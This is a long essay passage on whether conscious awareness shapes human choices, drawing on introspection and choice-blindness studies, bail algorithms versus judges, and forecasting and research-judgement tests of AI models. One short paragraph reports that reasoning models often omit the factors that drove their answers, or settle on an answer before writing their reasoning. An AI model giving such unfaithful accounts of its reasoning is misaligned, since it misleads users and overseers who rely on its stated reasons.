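In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by showing masked words the same way throughout and changing only what people had to do with them. Their 40 participants, all Polish speakers, each made 60 decisions of three kinds.

In the simplest kind of task, a participant might read "Edward is", followed by a masked "stupid" or "clever", and then say whether to advise a friend to hire him. The second kind adds some context: Mary wants to hire a physicist, the masked word describes John as a "physicist" or an "accountant", and the participant says whether she should hire him. In the third kind, Mary wants someone with a science degree, so the participant must also infer that a physicist would have one.

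People gave the right answer 58 per cent of the time in the simple decisions and 54 per cent when they needed the context. When they also had to make an inference, they did not reliably beat chance, which was 50 per cent. Each person made 20 decisions of each kind, so 58 per cent means between one and two more correct answers per person than expected by chance.

Remiszewski and colleagues suggest that consciousness helps people use information flexibly, as workspace theory predicts. Their results fit this, but a faint signal would probably fade with more steps whether or not people were aware of it. A useful comparison would be words that people can just about see, with accuracy in the simple decisions matched at 58 per cent. If accuracy fell similarly when the decisions got harder, the decline would have little to do with awareness.

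### What blindsight adds

In blindsight, the signal reaching the eye can be strong, but the damaged brain fails to make it conscious. When prompted, some patients can follow a target in the blind area with their eyes or a finger. Remiszewski and colleagues mention a patient known as TN, who walked along a corridor and smoothly avoided the obstacles.

TN's walk shows that unseen objects can guide an action in progress without a separate prompt for each one. But he had already set out to walk down the corridor. The obstacles affected where he put his feet but did not give him a new goal, so his walk is consistent with the thirsty patient's failure to reach for the water.

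Mathieson suggests that unseen information guides choices in much the same way as conscious information, but less well. Blindsight can't show that awareness itself makes the difference, because the brain damage that causes it also destroys much of the visual processing that other people have. The philosopher Ian Phillips also doubts that these patients lack awareness. He argues that they have faint, poor-quality conscious vision and say "I see nothing" because it is so unlike normal sight. If he is right, blindsight shows what people can do with very little awareness rather than without any.

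### Plans that take effect later

If-then plans can greatly change what people do. Mathieson describes a study of women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps within a month. All of those who had also specified when and where did so, compared with 53 per cent of those who had only the intention. In another study, 29 per cent of students took 20 minutes of vigorous exercise in the following week, compared with 39 per cent of those given information about heart disease and 91 per cent of those who also made a specific plan. A meta-analysis of 94 such tests found that the plans had a medium to large effect on whether people reached their goals.

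But everyone who made a plan was conscious of it, so these results don't show whether being conscious of it mattered. Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, thinks that once people have made a plan, the chosen situation prompts the action without any further conscious intention. So if consciousness helps, it probably does so when people form the plan.

Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, likewise think that conscious thought mostly influences an action well before it happens. They draw on the 2011 review, in which direct conscious control often impaired performance, as when a skilled player under pressure attends to each movement and plays worse.

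Baumeister and colleagues also challenge epiphenomenalists to run a psychology experiment without relying on conscious causes, since participants must understand the instructions and consent to take part. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the brain processes involved in understanding cause the participants' behaviour on their own. The challenge is harder to answer for anyone who thinks people could follow new instructions without being aware of them, because no experiment has clearly shown this.

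### Which choices seem to need awareness

Awareness seems to matter least for the timing and fine control of movements people have already decided to make. It seems to matter most when someone has to combine a new fact with other things she knows or act on it without being asked, and probably also when she has to learn which action is rewarded after an unfamiliar symbol. The evidence is suggestive at best, because awareness in these experiments nearly always comes with a stronger signal or a healthier brain.

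To choose surgery, the woman has to combine a scan, a waiting time and her hopes for her grandson. Nobody has got people to do anything comparable with facts they were unaware of. An unseen word can shift a few answers in a hundred, but that is far from showing that people could decide unconsciously to have an operation.

All of this evidence is about access, because the experimenters found out what people were aware of by asking them or by seeing what they could identify. A person who can say that she saw the word "physicist" has access to it. Masking the word takes away both her access to it and her experience of seeing it, so if she then chooses badly, either loss could be the reason. Asking better questions would not solve this, since any answer she gives about her experience also depends on access.

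Block imagined a patient, the "superblindsighter", who has trained himself to guess what is in his blind area without being prompted. He simply finds himself knowing that there is an X there, much as people find themselves knowing the answer to a sum. He can use this knowledge to reason, speak and act, but he has no visual experience of the X. If he made the same choices as a sighted person who had learned the same facts, the experience of seeing would have added nothing to those choices. As far as Block knew, no such patient existed.

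## Whether people know why they chose

The woman says she chose surgery because the pain had become unbearable and exercise had never helped. Whether she is right matters to both sides of the dispute over consciousness. If conscious reasons produce choices, people should usually be able to say what moved them, and their answers are valuable evidence. But if those answers are often wrong, it seems sensible to follow Skinner's advice and study a person's history and surroundings instead. Masicampo and Baumeister argue against the idea that conscious thought is in charge of behaviour. If it were, they say, people could presumably explain their actions accurately, and experiments suggest that they often can't.

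### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), describes the most famous of these experiments. In one, the researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. Knit, weave and sheerness seem much more plausible reasons for preferring one pair. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no, often with a worried glance.

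In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". When they later had to name a detergent, this pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

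People also reported influences that didn't exist. Some students read a novel extract that described a baby's filthy crib, and 86 per cent of them said this description had increased the emotional impact. Students who read the extract without the description found it just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as a stranger would, rather than looking inward and observing what happened. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving students a job applicant's file and varying five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The students then rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail.

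For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the students' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. The outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much the students liked her, their reports correlated −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which people must describe the influences on their choices more accurately than an informed outsider can.

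### Who was wrong?

Most of these studies compare groups, which makes it hard to say that any particular person was mistaken. In the detergent study, 20 per cent of students gave the target answer after learning the relevant word pair, and about 10 per cent would have given it anyway. So roughly half of those who gave it didn't need the cue. A student who said she chose "Tide" because her mother used it may have been right about her reason, and the experimenters could not know whether she had needed the cue. The correlations in the job applicant study have a similar weakness, because each one compares five pairs of averages, which can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them.

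The stockings seem like a clearer case, because anyone who praised the superior knit of one pair was wrong about the stockings. But she could still have been right about why she chose that pair. Perhaps it looked finer to her because she came to it last, and she chose it because it looked finer.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

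### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect an individual's mistakes about their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

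People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when switches they mentioned afterwards are included. Even these figures may be too high, because someone who spots one switch starts looking for others. Leaving out every trial after a person's first detection reduces the figures to about 8 and 20 per cent.

Some of the explanations could not have been true. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he had picked her for her dark hair. Other people described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a photograph of someone solemn. Independent raters found explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

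Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness". It occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Noticing and saying nothing

A participant who fails to complain may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer, without a card trick, and switched eight choices per person. In the first version, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56 per cent of the switches at the time, but picked out 84 per cent when the researchers later revealed the deception and showed them all the pairs. Their pupils had also widened at switches they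 did not report, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Many had thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment.

This is strong evidence about colour photographs on a screen, but weaker evidence about the original experiment, as Grassi and colleagues partly concede. When they used black-and-white faces, participants later picked out only 29 per cent of the switches they had not reported at the time, and wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the unswitched pairs. A card trick is also more convincing than a computer, and may persuade people that they have misremembered. Vogel found, in a thesis from Lund University, that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter tells them to look for it.

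However, noticing the switch doesn't make the explanations any more trustworthy. Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a switch, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, even though they knew they had chosen the other one. A listener could not have told that these reasons had nothing to do with the original decision.

A better objection is that the choices hardly mattered. Few people have a settled preference between two strangers' faces, and someone who is nearly indifferent may change her mind when she gets the other one. Grassi and colleagues found in both their experiments that people reported more switches when they had been confident of their choice, and they cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of switches. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate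 Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed roughly 10 per cent of switches at the time whether or not the choice was highly relevant to them, and over half when the experimenters asked later.

People may also explain their choices better with help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the face experiment, but sometimes kept the photograph face down while an interviewer guided participants back through the moment of choosing, asking what they had seen and felt. After these interviews, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to how they decide. The result shows at least that people can recall which face they chose, but they could still be wrong about what attracted them to it.

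### Checking stated reasons against a hundred choices

To find out whether people's reasons are correct, researchers need to know what actually moved them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, estimated this from each person's own choices, which avoids the problem with comparing groups. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which the researchers described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight w, multiplies it by the home's score x on that attribute, and adds up the results:

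value = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + w9x9

Suppose someone choosing between two homes cares only about size and kitchen, with weights of 0.75 and 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Home A is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715, and home B is worth 0.575, so this person should take A. Someone who cares equally about both would add the scores, giving 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, and should take B. One choice reveals little, but a computer can find the weights and the method that best fit 100 choices.

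The methods included three shortcuts, some of which people could combine. A person might decide on one attribute alone, give equal weight to everything she cares about, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only about 40 per cent of participants used the full calculation. Earlier researchers often assumed everyone did, so they may have marked correct reports as wrong.

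After choosing, participants said how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. In two studies of homes, each person's stated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights fitted to their choices. About half of these participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. In a third study, about films, the average was 0.57. Participants described their method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

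Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision researchers to predict the results for homes. The researchers' predictions about the method were about right, but on average they expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights.

The researchers then gave outsiders each participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights and method. The outsiders' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, at least for this kind of choice.

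That doesn't prove they observed their own thinking. A participant might remember how she chose her last flat and infer that size must have mattered again. Morris and colleagues doubt this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They suggest testing whether people can report the effect of a subtle visual cue that changes their choices in an unexpected way.

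The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues set out the attributes in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about those same attributes. This meets Newell and Shanks's requirement that questions concern the information that guided the choice. But someone could answer every question correctly without realising that, say, the order of the homes had also affected her choice. People seem fairly good at saying how much they cared about the features they compared, but poor at detecting influences they would never think of as reasons.

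The woman can probably say whether pain or recovery time mattered more to her, but she would be less likely to know whether she leaned towards surgery because the surgeon described it last.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can also give fluent reasons that leave out what drove an answer. Wang cites evidence that models trained to write out their reasoning often omit factors they use, and sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning that appears to lead to it. If such a model recommends surgery and cites the patient's pain score, its answer may have depended on her age. At first, the stated reason is only what Wang calls a rationale. Its fluency is weak evidence that it is true, as it is when people explain why they chose a face they did not choose.

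Models are easier to check than the woman, though, because researchers can't rerun her decision with one fact changed. They can give a model the same file with a different age, or alter a step in its written reasoning, and see whether its answer changes.

### Being conscious of a cause without knowing that it is one

In 1931 the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said his hint had helped.

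These people had presumably seen the cord move, just as the shoppers could see where the stockings lay and the students could remember their word pairs. They were conscious of the cause but did not know that it had influenced them. In the experiments with masked words, by contrast, people could not see the influence. To know that position affected her choice, a shopper would have to know what she would have picked if the stockings had been in a different order, and she can't find that out by examining her experience, however clear it is.

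Masicampo and Baumeister therefore set too high a standard for conscious thought, because a conscious state could control what someone does even if she is bad at identifying causes. Suppose that feeling her pain made the woman decide to ring the hospital, but a month later she tells a friend that she did it for her grandson. She would be wrong about the cause, but a conscious feeling would still have caused her decision.

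Even an accurate report of why someone made a choice doesn't show that being aware of the reason affected the choice. A participant who says that she chose homes mainly for their size is probably right that size influenced her choices. But the same brain process might have compared the sizes, made the choice and later produced the report, with her awareness playing no part, as an epiphenomenalist would expect.

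## Whether automated systems can decide well without consciousness

In some American courts, a formula scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release him until trial. Hardly anyone thinks the formula feels anything. If it could take over the judge's decisions and make them well, someone might conclude that consciousness has no part in deciding. Behaviourism suggests an argument for replacing the judge:

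- What a person decides depends on her situation and her history.
- So some function takes those facts as evidence and gives her action as the result.
- Anything that computes this function will make the same decisions.
- So it can replace her, and nothing is lost.

The last step doesn't follow. It assumes that her decisions were good, and that it doesn't matter who or what makes them.

### Skinner's programme of control

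Skinner wanted to change people's surroundings so that they would behave better, not to hand their choices to machines. In his 1971 book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, he attacked the idea of "autonomous man", an inner agent who originates a person's actions. He expected science to strip away this agent's functions and, in a passage Chomsky quotes, "transfer them one by one to the controlling environment". That is a claim about what explains behaviour, but Skinner also argued that, because the environment controls people whether they like it or not, specialists such as teachers, therapists and police should arrange it deliberately and live under the same controls themselves.

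In 1971 Time magazine described a mental hospital where patients kept turning up late for dinner. Staff began shutting the dining room doors 20 minutes after the bell, then gradually cut this to five minutes, and most patients started arriving promptly. Skinner said they hurried "because they want to", but the magazine pointed out that they would otherwise go hungry.

Chomsky replied that Skinner's science doesn't imply any policy of control, and he thought it would suit an anarchist as well as a Nazi. Skinner had proposed the survival of the culture as a goal, but he had not said whether a culture that extended individual rights would have survived. Chomsky also denied that being predictable stops people from choosing. An observer could predict that most people would obey a tyrant who threatened them, but they would still be choosing to obey, whereas someone who falls off a tower doesn't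 choose to obey the law of gravity.

Skinner's best answer is that people are already controlled by influences that are accidental or arranged by careless and selfish people. This is a good reason to examine those influences, but it doesn't establish what we should aim for. Arguments for automation can have the same gap, because we can know how a judge decides without knowing how she should.

### Copying a judge

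In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find simple rules that describe the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decide whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail or can leave without paying, on a "personal bond". For each magistrate, a computer searched for small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants.

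About 18 per cent of the 22,361 decisions didn't fit any of the good trees. The researchers removed these and fitted new trees to the rest, with at most five questions in a row. The new trees matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Before the removal, the best trees had reached 85 per cent for only four. The new result makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that fitted worst.

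Even if a program could copy a magistrate's decisions perfectly, someone would still have to choose which magistrate to copy. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases. At least one of the two must be getting many of these cases wrong, and a program that copied that magistrate would get them wrong too. The researchers didn't examine what defendants did after their release, so we can't tell from their results which magistrate was better.

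Surprisingly, a copy can still do better than the original. Suppose a judge's usual rule gives the right answer in 75 cases out of 100, but tiredness or distraction makes her do the opposite of what her rule says in a random tenth of cases. She will then be right in

0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70

cases out of 100. A model trained on her decisions can't predict the random lapses, so it learns the rule and gets 75. It will still repeat the 25 mistakes that come from the rule itself.

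Something like this seems to happen in real courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores, including a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. But the judges consistently gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. A model that copied the judges would tend to repeat this mistake. To correct it, a model has to learn from what defendants did rather than from what judges decided.

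### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as who would do well at college or reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one study, college counsellors who could interview students and read their files predicted grades no better than a formula that used only each student's school rank and aptitude test score.

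In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared predictions made by formulas with those made by experts. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest they were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

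That last result counts against the view that people decide better because they can meet someone and get a feeling about them. The interview gave the experts more information, but they seem to have used it badly.

These were predictions, though, and most of them concerned a fixed question with a clear answer. A formula that forecasts grades doesn't decide whom a college should admit. Someone had to choose to predict grades and find out which facts were worth measuring.

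### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it. Anyone who knows about the injury would be right to ignore the prediction.

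Experts overrule formulas too often because they treat too many cases as exceptions. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and in two of the other 20 the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If she overrules it only in those two cases, the total rises to 82. But suppose she also overrules it in ten ordinary cases that seem special to her, and the formula was right about eight of them. She corrects two errors and introduces eight, so the total falls to 76, which is lower than the formula's score without her.

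Manchanda and colleagues found what look like real broken legs when they read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions that no good decision tree had predicted. Every one involved either a mistake in the records or a fact that the magistrate had and the data lacked. One defendant had missed an earlier court date because he was in custody elsewhere. Two other men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, but only the one whose assault was much less violent got a personal bond.

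This is good evidence that magistrates respond to details missing from the database. It is weaker evidence that those details explain each decision, because the researchers took them partly from the magistrates' written reasons, and people can sincerely give reasons that didn't affect their choice. It also doesn't show that the magistrates used the details well.

### Judges and risk scores, alone and together

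It is hard to tell whether a formula would make better bail decisions than a judge, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. The judge may have jailed him because of something she saw at the hearing, so it isn't safe to assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem because the New York courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The lenient judges released many people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the researchers could see what such people did. They estimated that following their algorithm could cut crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime.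 The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk.

These are simulations of an algorithm that the courts didn't use. The scores that courts do use are usually simpler and have done less well. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that combines nine facts about a defendant. They found that the score alone made more mistakes than the judges and would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people.

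The same group ran the first randomised trial of such a score in a working court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. They made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who didn't see it. *Triage Score* (2026) develops methods for comparing a judge alone, a judge with a score and a score alone, using data from another randomised trial of the same score, in Utah.

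A good formula can probably beat the average judge at predicting who will come back to court, but giving judges a score hasn't yet made much difference. They often overrule it, and their results vary widely. In a study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were much less likely than the others to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although that predicts little about how a defendant will behave.

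### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner comparison, because people and programs answer the same questions and the outcomes eventually become known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points.

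The best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another test, the best models have probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

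An older question shows how people's extra associations can mislead them. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend. The professionals gave it 78 per cent, because he had gone in the two previous years and had been attending events with Donald Trump. The bots gave it 20 per cent, and one of them cited the lack of any current report that he planned to go. He didn't go. On the measure used earlier for Centaur, −ln p, where lower is better, the professionals scored 1.51 and the bots 0.22. One question can't show who forecasts better, but the professionals' reasoning resembles that of an expert who mistakenly thinks a case has a special fact, like the broken leg, that should change the prediction.

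### Choosing what to research

Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would have agreed with them on 77 per cent.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers at first agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements they felt strongly confident about, which raised agreement to 68 per cent. Agreement reached 77 per cent when they kept only the pairs with a large difference in score. People are therefore better than models at picking what other people will pick,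 at least when the difference is large.

The test doesn't show whether the models are better at picking good research, because it counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even if the proposal it preferred would have led to the more important discovery. This is again the problem of copying a judge, and nobody has yet done the research that could show whether the model or the researchers were right.

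*IdeaTaste* (2026) goes a little further. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as people did, but seldom the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from a model rated the models' proposals lower than the human papers, especially for expected success. The models' most unusual ideas were rated lowest, so they don't seem to have been brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. But this study has a similar limit, because the ratings are still human opinions about what will succeed.

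The weakness doesn't extend to all research judgement. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, though they mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI has overtaken human experts at directing its own experiments. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

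### Where people's advantages come from

When people do better than a machine, they usually differ from it in ways other than consciousness, and those differences often seem enough to explain why they do better.

The judges who beat the algorithm had more information. Angelova and colleagues collected further details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and gave these to a model. The model then predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. So the better judges' advantage came at least partly from facts that anyone could enter in a database.

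Other facts are harder to write down. A judge at a hearing might notice that a defendant seems truly sorry, and she may recognise remorse partly because she has felt it herself. If so, her experience could give her information that a formula lacks. To test this, researchers could give a model recordings of the hearings and see whether the judge still did better. They would also have to check whether her impressions improved her decisions, because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a defendant's manner can mislead a judge as well as inform her.

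A doctor who learns that the professor has broken his leg can work out that he will probably stay at home. A language model can do the same, though the formulas of 1954 couldn't. This involves applying a fact from one area of life to a forecast in another, which is roughly what workspace theorists think consciousness is for. Unless language models are conscious, using an unexpected fact in this way doesn't require consciousness, though people may still need it to do so.

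Goals can also make a person's decision differ from a formula's. A risk score gives a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a court jails a defendant. Let L be the harm of releasing someone who then misses his court date, and J the harm of jailing someone who would have turned up. If p is the probability that he will miss the date, jailing him does less expected harm than releasing him when

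pL > (1 − p)J, or p > J/(J + L)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a defendant with a risk of 60 per cent goes to jail. If jailing someone needlessly is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent and he goes free. A judge who releases him may accept the formula's estimate of the risk but give more weight to keeping innocent people out of jail. She may also consider things that aren't in the formula, such as whether he would lose his job if jailed.

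The felt-value theory may be right that people have goals because some things feel good or bad to them. If so, a court's formula would depend on conscious people to choose which outcomes it should help avoid, but it could still apply the threshold they set without having feelings.

Training seems the most likely explanation for the rest. The professional forecasters' lead over the bots almost vanished in about a year, while the bots got better models and methods. The forecasters presumably didn't become less conscious in that time. So either their lead never depended on consciousness, or the bots became conscious that year, and there is no particular reason to believe they did.

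People's lead over models in judging research might disappear too. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. When the two proposals in a pair answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. The models seem to apply the wrong standard for good research, which training could correct. Researchers may be guided by a feeling that one project is more promising, but such feelings can't have been very reliable, because the researchers agreed on little more than half of the pairs before discussion.

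None of this proves that consciousness gives people no advantage. If people still made better decisions than a machine with the same information, goals and training, that would be some evidence that consciousness helps. So far, nobody has made a comparison that equalises all three.

### Unnecessary for a task, but not idle in people

If a system can make a kind of decision well without being conscious, then consciousness isn't necessary for doing so. Large language models may or may not be conscious, so their success at forecasting is weaker evidence than it looks. It is much safer to assume that the formulas Meehl studied weren't conscious. A clerk could work them out with pencil and paper without knowing what the numbers meant, and they were at least as accurate as trained experts on many tasks.

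Consciousness may still have helped the experts. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers without pencil and paper, but most people would get the answer wrong without them. Similarly, an expert might need to be aware of a patient's symptoms to weigh them, even though a formula can combine the same symptoms without awareness. To find out, researchers would have to change the expert's awareness and see what happened to her predictions, because comparing her with a formula doesn't test whether she needs it.

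Sritriratanarak and Garcia argue that animals have an awareness that lets them tell real dangers from imagined ones. They conclude that machines, which don't need automatic fear reactions, could reach any level of intelligence without this awareness. Their argument shows how something could be essential to the way animals decide but unnecessary for a machine, although it isn't about feeling.

The woman's hospital could one day let software choose between surgery and exercise for its patients. Suppose it chose surgery for her, and she did well. The software would have chosen well without feeling any pain, but this wouldn't show that her own pain played no part when she chose the same operation. The software would also have used the pain scores in her file, so if her pain led her to give those scores, her pain influenced the software's decision too.

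## Whether human judgement has a value that accuracy does not measure

Even if the hospital's software chose between surgery and exercise as well as the best surgeons do, some people would object to letting it decide for the woman with back pain. They might think that the software has nothing at stake, that nobody could hold it responsible for a bad decision, or that it can't understand what her pain is like. Making the software more accurate would not answer any of these objections.

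### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. According to David Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He was more disturbed when a practising psychiatrist, Kenneth Colby, seriously imagined giving such programs part of a therapist's work.

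Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never let computers make certain decisions. He accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions and might get some of them right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

Suppose two judges would jail a defendant who is planning to flee, one because the defendant has fled twice before and the other because she dislikes his accent. They are equally accurate, but only the first treats him fairly. So Weizenbaum was right that the basis of a decision matters as well as the result. However, the second judge is conscious, and a program that used the defendant's record and ignored his accent would have a better basis for its decision than she does, whether or not it felt anything.

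Weizenbaum also worried about how such programs would affect their users. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he denied that he had set any limit on how intelligent computers could become. He would object to machine psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because a lobotomy also cures some disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and compared this to surgeons who see everyone that way after years of cutting and sewing.

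This is a claim about the effects of machine therapy, and researchers could test it by following patients. The comparison with surgeons doesn't support Weizenbaum's case much, because surgeons are conscious and, by his own account, many of them still treat people as objects.

### Having something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gave a fuller account of what computers lack in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He called what they do "reckoning", which is manipulating representations without understanding what they represent. "Judgment", as he used the word, requires a thinker who is committed to the world, revises their beliefs when the world turns out to be different, and takes responsibility for what follows.

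In *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), Lucy Keer discusses one of Smith's examples, in which a computer is told to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the new stick because it can't distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot.

An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith might answer that the computer would still be looking for whatever fits a description, which now includes the number. But people also recognise things by their features, and a good enough copy can fool them. To separate people from the computer, Smith needs the further point that a person who discovers the swap will mind having got it wrong. He held that a system must care about the difference between right and wrong answers, and that nothing matters to the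 computers we build. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

"Caring" here could mean giving something weight, checking for mistakes and working to correct them. A system could do this without feeling anything. The agent that Solms and colleagues designed already has a stake in this limited sense, since it must meet its needs to "survive". Caring could also mean being pleased or distressed by how things turn out, which requires phenomenal consciousness. Smith doesn't clearly say which he meant. Keer likewise complains that she can't tell where he is describing a specific mechanism and where he is leaving a gap for a future theory to fill.

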